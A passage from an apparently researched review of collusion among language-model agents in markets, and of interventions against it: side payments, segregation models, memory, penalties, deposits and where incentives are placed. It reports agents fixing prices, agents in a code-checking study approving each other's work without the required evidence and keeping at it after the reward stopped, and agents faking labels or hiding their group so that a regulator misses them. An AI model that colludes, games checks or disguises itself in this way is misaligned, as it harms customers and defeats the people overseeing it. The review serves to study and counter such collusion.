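The same number follows from the group's total, which is 30 under collusion and 18 plus the subsidy under competition. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a study of payments between language-model agents, also counts each payment as a loss to the sender and an equal gain to the recipient, so payments cancel out in the total. More generally, if n sellers would each lose L, the required subsidy rises from L to nL. In Lee's market with four sellers, it would rise from 0.12 to 0.48 per round.

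Bargaining also weakens the case for incentives in general, but it removes the cost advantage of targeted subsidies over dispersed ones. If the regulator pays every seller once the arrangement ends, the group compares 30 with 18 plus three subsidies. A subsidy above 4 each is then enough, for a total of just over 12, the same as for a single seller who can bargain. Without bargaining, targeting one seller would have cost only a third as much.

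The figure of 12 assumes that the sellers bargain successfully. If only one of the other two is willing to pay, a subsidy above 8 is enough. Letting players pay one another does not guarantee that the group will do what is best for it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) describes earlier work on games where such payments make every stable outcome worse than one the players could have reached.

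The seller who stays must also trust the others to pay. AI agents may solve this problem with contracts that software enforces. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents played a board game where each had to cross squares of different colours to reach a goal. In one version, the agents could negotiate a transfer of up to 20 points from a player that reached the goal. A separate model wrote down the terms, both agents had to accept them, and software transferred the points.

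Wyse and colleagues designed these contracts to support useful cooperation, and found that negotiated contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. But colluding sellers could use the same kind of contract to compensate a member who was tempted to leave.

### Which collusive groups hold together

Sellers can also collude without paying one another. In *Market sharing agreements and collusive networks*, Belleflamme and Bloch (2004) study firms that each have a home market and can agree in pairs to stay out of each other's. They find that stable networks consist of alliances of different sizes, all above a minimum size, in which every member has an agreement with every other member.

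*Collusive networks in market-sharing agreements under the presence of an antitrust authority* (Roldán, 2012) explains where the minimum comes from. An agreement removes a rival from a firm's home market, but the firm gives up its profit in the partner's market. When both markets have the same number of firms, the agreement pays only if removing a rival at least doubles the firm's profit at home.

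In Roldán's example with five firms, removing a rival always multiplies profit by about 2.7. Without an antitrust authority, the stable networks are an alliance of three alongside an alliance of two, an alliance of four with one firm outside, or an alliance of all five. The alliances of three and two do not merge because a firm in the smaller one would have to give up access to a less crowded, more profitable market. If firms can also cancel all their agreements at once, only the network with alliances of three and two remains stable. Firms in larger alliances have more to gain from leaving because they regain access to several markets with few competitors.

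The minimum size of a lasting alliance depends on how quickly profits rise as rivals disappear. In a standard model with linear demand, a firm's profit is proportional to 1/(n + 1)², where n is the number of firms, so profit doubles only when the last rival leaves. Among five firms, only an alliance of all five can last, and even that fails if members can cancel all their agreements at once. Incentives that draw a single firm out of the alliance would therefore end collusion under linear demand, but in Roldán's example they could leave smaller alliances intact. The case for dispersed incentives is stronger where small alliances are unprofitable.

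None of these results depends on similarity between agents. The alliances would look like clusters on a map of agreements, but shared profits hold them together, so reducing homophily would not necessarily break them up.

### Changing colour

Agents in the swap model cannot change colour, but AI agents can display a false label. The agents studied by Del Giudice and colleagues sorted themselves by label even when the labels were wrong. Suppose 80% of buyers and 80% of sellers in a market belong to family X and the rest to Y, and each buyer is four times as likely to choose any given seller with its own family's label as one with the other label. A seller from Y then makes 0.74 times as many sales as the average seller. Its sales would rise by 45% if it alone switched to X's label, and would almost double if it could show each buyer that buyer's own label.

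If every seller did this, the labels would carry no information, and buyers would choose as if they had no preference. Clusters based on labels would disappear even without incentives to prevent them.

Partial disguise can make a market look more divided when it is becoming less so. If the two families are equal in size and half of Y's sellers display X's label, X's buyers go from making 80% of their purchases from sellers labelled X to making 92%, but the share they buy from sellers that really belong to X falls from 80% to 62%.

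Agents might also copy the most common label among their partners, as in the Flip Schelling Process, where the effect of copying depended on the shape of the network.

Disguise is a greater problem for dispersed incentives if agents can fake the trait that earns the reward. In Zhao and Randall's simulated population, 10% of agents are poor and blue, and at a tolerance of 0.025 the theorem requires this share to stay below about 17%. Another 40% are rich and blue. If more than about one in six of these could pass as poor, the theorem would no longer apply. Blue agents could then fill more of the incentive sites in their own half of the lattice, leaving poor red agents less reason to move in. Disguise can therefore make dispersed incentives ineffective, as well as unnecessary when agents' labels are false. An incentive that relies on a second trait needs a way to verify that trait.

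Colluding agents could also hide that they belong together. If they recognised one another through private messages but displayed different labels, a regulator looking for clusters by label would miss them.

### Agents that remember

Memory can preserve clusters that would otherwise break up. In *Aging effects in Schelling segregation model*, Abella, San Miguel and Ramasco (2022) simulate agents that become less likely to consider moving the longer they have been satisfied where they are. After t satisfied rounds, an agent considers moving with probability 1/(t + 2), which is 1% after 98 rounds.

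With this attachment, the board stays segregated even when agents tolerate seven-eighths of their neighbours being unlike them, whereas without it the board becomes mixed at about three-quarters. This is because satisfied agents in the original model often move anyway, which breaks up clusters when tolerance is high, and attachment suppresses these moves.

This makes the timing of dispersed incentives important. Agents that have spent a long time in a cluster would be slow to respond to an incentive elsewhere. If the incentives were present from the start, the same attachment could help keep a mixed arrangement in place.

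Memory can also keep collusion going after the reward for it ends. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that had to check each other's work but learned to approve it without the required evidence. They often continued after the reward stopped, even when told it had stopped. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour. When the reward continued and only one agent lost its memory or was replaced by a different model, the pair often began to collude again.

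These agents were breaking a checking rule, not fixing prices, so the result may not carry over fully to markets. It still weakens the case for any method that changes only the rewards, because agents can keep doing what they learned under the old rewards.

### Agents that care about others

Concern for others can reduce segregation, though sometimes only a little. *Extending Schelling’s segregation model from self orientation to social orientation* (Yu and Jin, 2025) simulates agents that consider how a move would affect their new neighbours. Under the most effective rule, an agent chooses a place where it would be satisfied, its arrival would not reduce the number of satisfied neighbours, and as few neighbours as possible would be dissatisfied.

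This rule lowered the segregation index from 2.384 to 2.079 and still left every agent satisfied, but the board remained highly segregated. A random arrangement would score 0, and one where all neighbours were alike would score about 3.2 at the simulated vacancy rate of 20%. When no more than 10% of places were vacant, the rules sometimes left a few agents dissatisfied.

A few altruists can have a much larger effect in the city of blocks. *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) adds agents that move only if the move raises everyone's total satisfaction. In a city of 3,240 agents and 36 blocks, its equations predict no improvement until about 2% of agents are altruists. Average satisfaction reaches its maximum at about 3.5%, or 113 agents.

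The altruists leave the crowded blocks and gather in a nearly empty one. Once enough have gathered, the block attracts selfish agents, who move in and relieve the crowding elsewhere. When the block is more than half full, the altruists leave and start again in another. The 113 altruists are just enough to half-fill one block.

This strengthens the case for paying a few agents to go where others are missing and move on once others arrive, and weakens the case for large rewards at fixed places. But Jensen and colleagues warn against applying the model directly to real systems, where people disagree about what is best for everyone. The city in their model also has only one kind of agent, so the altruists relieve crowding rather than separation by colour.

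How the blocks are connected also affects the outcome. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020), in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, connect them in a star instead of a lattice. Selfish agents can then reach the best outcome by themselves, and adding altruists gradually lowers average satisfaction.

In a market, the effect of altruism depends on whose welfare the agents care about. If the seller in the earlier example gives her two partners' losses a third of the weight she gives her own, she will leave only for a subsidy above 4 + 8/3, or about 6.7, even if nobody pays her to stay. If she gives their losses full weight, the subsidy must exceed 12, as it does with bargaining. Concern for fellow sellers therefore helps sustain collusion, while concern for the customers who pay the higher prices would give her a reason to leave.

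## Which interventions work against collusion, and does placement matter?

An incentive site in Zhao and Randall's model attracts agents that have one trait and leaves other agents indifferent. The operator of an agent market could build something similar from a tool, a data source or a queue of paid tasks, as long as agents can use it only from a particular place. If agents could use it from anywhere and message anyone, its placement wouldn't matter. So suppose the market consists of separate chat rooms and each agent deals only with others in its room.

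Some seats in these rooms come with free live price data, which attracts only agents that lack it, so the second trait is lacking data. This trait has to be more common in one family than in the other, which could easily happen. For example, one developer might bundle price data with its model while another leaves owners to buy their own.

### One market, two layouts

Suppose a market has 20 rooms of 20 seats and 200 agents from each of two families, X and Y. Price data is missing for 80% of X's agents and 20% of Y's. The operator can pay for 200 feeds.

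In the centralised layout, ten rooms have a feed at every seat and the other ten have none. If the agents that lack data fill the feed rooms, those rooms will hold 160 agents from X and 40 from Y, making them 80% X even if no agent cares about family. If agents do prefer their own family, they can separate completely, with eight feed rooms holding only X and two only Y, and two of the rooms without feeds holding only X and eight only Y. Every feed is then in use and no room is mixed, so the feeds do not counteract homophily.

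In the dispersed layout, every room has ten feeds. If the families separate into ten rooms each, Y's rooms have 100 feeds but only 40 agents that need one. The other 60 feeds are wasted, and 60 of X's agents go without. Every feed is used only if 60 of X's agents move into Y's rooms. With as little mixing as possible, twelve rooms end up half X and half Y, and the other eight each have only one family.

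The formula for the long-run probabilities shows how strongly the feeds must attract agents. Each mixed room has 10 × 10 = 100 unlike links, so this arrangement has 1,200 more unlike links than complete separation and 60 more agents using a feed they need. It is the more probable of the two if γ^60 > λ^1200, or

γ > λ^20.

At λ = 1.1 an incentive of 6.7 is enough, but at λ = 2 it would have to exceed a million. The threshold is λ raised to the number of seats in a room, because an agent in a larger room has more same-family partners to lose. In rooms of four seats with two feeds each, the threshold at λ = 2 would be only 16. Like the chessboard comparison, this calculation ignores the number of arrangements of each kind.

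If both families lacked data equally often, separation would waste no feeds, so the dispersed layout would leave it undisturbed.

Another intervention is to pay agents to deal with other families. In the link-choice formula, a bonus that makes every outside partner g times as likely to be chosen reduces the same-family preference λ to λ/g. A bonus with g = 4 therefore cancels a fourfold preference, without a second trait or a decision about placement. But the bonus depends on family labels, which agents can fake, and two agents could collect it by making pointless deals with each other, whereas a data feed is useful only to an agent that needs the data.

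Neither the feeds nor the bonus acts on prices, so sellers in a mixed room could still collude.

### Whom to push, and in which direction

Economists have studied placement for agents that stay where they are. Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, consider a planner who can strengthen or weaken each agent's incentive to act. Agent i chooses an action aᵢ, such as how much to invest, and in their basic example its payoff is

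aᵢ × (bᵢ + β × the sum of its neighbours' actions) − aᵢ²/2.

An agent's best action is bᵢ, an incentive the planner controls, plus β times the sum of its neighbours' actions. If β is positive, agents' actions reinforce one another, because a neighbour's investment makes an agent's own investment more worthwhile. If β is negative, their actions offset one another.

The planner has a fixed budget, and each plan uses an amount equal to the sum of the squared changes in incentives. One large change therefore uses more of the budget than several small ones with the same total. The planner aims to maximise the agents' combined payoff, which in equilibrium is half the sum of their squared actions.

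The solution uses the network's eigenvectors, which are patterns of values that stay in the same proportions when each agent's value is replaced by the sum of its neighbours' values. If all incentives start at zero, the best plan puts the whole budget into one of these patterns. When actions reinforce one another, the plan pushes all agents in the same direction, and pushes well-connected agents hardest. When actions offset one another, it splits the network into two sets, with most links running between them, and pushes the sets in opposite directions. Nonzero initial incentives also affect the plan, but Galeotti and colleagues prove that this effect fades as the budget grows.

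In one example, four agents form a line, A–B–C–D, and β is either 0.3 or −0.3. The budget is 4, so an even plan gives each agent a push of 1.

| Actions | Plan | Pushes on A, B, C, D | Resulting actions | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | Even | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.64, 2.13, 2.13, 1.64 | 7.23 |
| Reinforce | Best | 0.74, 1.20, 1.20, 0.74 | 1.44, 2.34, 2.34, 1.44 | 7.55 |
| Offset | Even | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83, 0.58, 0.58, 0.83 | 1.02 |
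| Offset | Best | 0.74, −1.20, 1.20, −0.74 | 1.44, −2.34, 2.34, −1.44 | 7.55 |

Spreading the budget evenly loses only about 4% of the possible payoff when actions reinforce one another, but it wastes most of the budget when they offset one another, because encouraging A discourages B and vice versa. Part of the sevenfold difference arises because the model values negative actions as much as positive ones. If actions could not fall below zero, pushing A and C by 1.41 each and leaving B and D alone would give a payoff of 2.0, about twice that of the even plan.

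Colluding sellers already raise their own combined payoff, so a regulator has a different aim. Suppose sellers' high prices reinforce one another and the regulator wants to lower the four agents' total action. In the same line, the best plan lowers the total by 7.60 and the even plan by 7.54, a difference of less than 1%. If the sellers instead choose quantities, which offset one another, and the regulator wants more output, the best plan pushes all four upwards and beats the even plan by 1.5%. The advice to push neighbours in opposite directions therefore does not apply to fighting collusion. Placement should matter more in networks where a few agents have most of the links.

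### Fines, damages and deposits

Penalties act on collusion directly. *Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for when they should deter it:

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the probability that evidence triggers a sanction and S is the expected loss if it does. In Lee's market with four sellers, colluding earned each seller an extra 0.12 per round. If collusion triggered a sanction one time in four, the sanction would have to cost at least 0.48.

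The experiment in *Institutional AI* put two firms in a market with two products. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, and collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product. A "governance graph" listed a firm's possible states (active, warned, fined, suspended) and the rules for moving between them. A program without a language model monitored the public market data and applied the rules. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%, and firms could earn credits by competing again.

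| | No rules | Written ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

Each column covers 90 runs. The governance graph lowered the average level of collusion for all six combinations of models, including the three that paired models from different developers. The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it.

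The graph seems to have worked mostly by punishing collusion after it began. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension. The program checked for specialisation and market concentration, the same two measures that define the collusion level, so firms might have learned to stay below the thresholds without competing fully. Their combined profit fell by 16%, but an unknown part of that drop came from the fines.

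Agents can respond to a penalty without knowing that it exists. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. One intervention deducted expected damages from their profits. The deduction grew with each agent's accumulated overcharge and with the probability of detection, which rose with the price. The agents saw only the reduced profit, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

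The collusion index here is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the joint-monopoly price. It fell from 0.57 without intervention to 0.24 when the prompt warned agents that someone was monitoring the market, and to 0.08 with damages. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the two-seller competitive price lowered the index to −0.37, measured against the competitive price for the three-seller market.

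These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs. They also come from a single version of the prompt, which told agents not to undermine profitability. Under a second version, which mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.17 without any intervention. Changing a sentence in the prompt therefore lowered prices more than the damages did, but an owner who profits from high prices has no reason to make that change.

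A third approach gives colluders a reason to betray one another. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten agents sharing out tasks worth 100 each, where some could collude to keep others from the best tasks or block their way. Every agent paid a deposit on joining. An agent that reported its group before any damage occurred received the other members' deposits.

Without a deposit, all three models tested always colluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a deposit of 1,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded 63% of the time at that level and stopped only at 2,000. Deposits worked less well without the reward for reporting. Without it, DeepSeek's collusion rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000, which deterrence theory would not predict.

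This scheme might fail if colluders can compensate one another, because the reward only moves money within the group. A fine paid to an outsider avoids this weakness. Liu and colleagues anticipate that colluders could demand collateral from members or retaliate against informers, and they keep reports anonymous. When they removed anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

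### Collusion that outlasts its reward

These experiments all had penalties in place from the start, whereas Cahyono introduced them only after collusion had formed. In each episode, two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed acceptance only on the basis of the complete log, which was 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, while messages could hold only 200. Following the rules therefore meant rejecting everything. But a correct verdict on the work earned 10 points, so agents usually gained by accepting.

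Cahyono saved a pair's history once the two agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then resumed from that point several times, making one change each time. Each model contributed 15 histories. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work in the next few episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
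| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance if the reward had also stopped, but only because the newcomer followed the rules. The remaining agent still accepted 56% to 99% of the newcomer's work, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, the pair colluded again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

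The 10-point penalty did not work, but a larger one might have. Ten points only cancelled the 10 points agents earned for correctly accepting good work, so they gained nothing by rejecting it. The same penalty might also have worked if it had applied before the habit formed.

Partial memory wipes were unreliable. Deleting past messages between the agents ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% in Gemini and had no effect in DeepSeek.

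Making the rule possible to follow worked immediately. Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work to test whether the colluding agents would now read the logs. They accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, while agents with wiped memories accepted none. Price-fixing has no equally simple fix, because sellers profit from high prices even when every rule is easy to follow.

### How the interventions compare

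These results use different measures and different models, so they do not give a ranking.

| Intervention | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding family labels | Del Giudice and colleagues | Match between clusters and families at most 0.08, against 0.24–0.76 in the two games with true labels |
| Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program | Keppo and colleagues | Prices 2–8% above the competitive level, against 22% |
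| Written ban | *Institutional AI* | Severe collusion in 44% of runs, against 50% |
| Governance graph | *Institutional AI* | Severe collusion in 5.6% of runs, against 50% |
| Damages | Garra | Collusion index 0.08, against 0.57 |
| Random third seller | Garra | Collusion index −0.37, against 0.57 |
| Deposits and paid reporting | Liu and colleagues | No collusion by two models at deposits of 1,000 and 2,000, against 100% without deposits |
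| Wiping both memories as the reward stops | Cahyono | Joint acceptance in 0% of episodes, against 78–100% with memories intact |

Hiding labels is the easiest of these interventions, and it removes the clusters that labels create. It probably wouldn't lower prices much, since several groups of sellers in Lee's experiment colluded without seeing any family labels. Mixing algorithms can lower prices, but a market's operator usually cannot choose which algorithms its members use.

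Penalties are better suited to collusion itself, because they apply whatever brought the colluders together. They also work on simpler programs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes Q-learning agents on competing platforms whose collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But to detect collusion, an operator must be able to tell whether high prices result from collusion or from high costs. The simulations avoided this problem because the experimenter knew the competitive price exactly.

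### What is known about placement

None of the penalty experiments varied where the incentives were placed. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the deposit, but every agent paid the same amount. Garra and *Institutional AI* both applied the same rules to both firms, and a two-firm market offers few ways to vary placement. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion between language-model agents, identifies the communication network as one of three factors in a coalition's success. Placement could therefore plausibly affect collusion, but *Colosseum* did not test this.

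In the closest experiment, researchers placed stubborn agents rather than incentives. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour came from four language models. Linked agents repeatedly tried to agree on one of two words. After all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some with agents that always used the other word, and measured how many replacements it took to make everyone switch.

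On the network with the most unevenly distributed links, the median was 3% of the population when the stubborn agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least-connected positions. This order held in every condition tested. If incentives can recruit agents that refuse to collude, placing them in the best-connected positions might achieve the same effect with about a fifth as many agents as random placement. Those positions would be just as useful to agents trying to start collusion. But agreeing on a word costs an agent no money, whereas abandoning a high price affects a seller's profit.

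In *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023) varied the placement of rewards in a simulation of 5,000 much simpler agents. Each agent could either cooperate with its neighbours or exploit them, and in the main version it then copied its most successful neighbour. An outside investor rewarded cooperators across the whole population, only those in uncooperative neighbourhoods, or only the best-connected ones.

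On networks with hubs and few closed triangles of links, small rewards spread over many cooperators could leave fewer cooperators than no rewards. The rewards sustained isolated cooperators among agents that exploited them, and the exploiters' high scores then encouraged other agents to copy the exploiters. Avoiding this required much larger rewards or rewards for nearly all cooperators. In the main version, the problem was largely absent on networks with more closed triangles.

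Other work on simple agents also supports favouring hubs. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), a review, reports that cooperation thrives when the best-connected members of each group receive the largest share of its payoff. *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014) addresses placement more directly. Its model has a fixed pool of rewards or fines, and one parameter shifts the pool towards agents with many links or agents with few.

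This evidence gives little support to spreading a small budget thinly. It doesn't contradict Zhao and Randall, however, because their "central" sites form one block of neighbouring positions, whereas central in the sense used here means hubs, which can be scattered across a network. Every position on their lattice has six links, so there are no hubs to favour.

Researchers could test the effect of placement directly with language-model agents in the market with chat rooms. They could put the same 200 feeds into ten rooms or spread them over all twenty, keeping the agents and total spending unchanged. Comparing who shares a room would test the model's prediction about clusters, and comparing prices would show whether breaking up the clusters reduces collusion.
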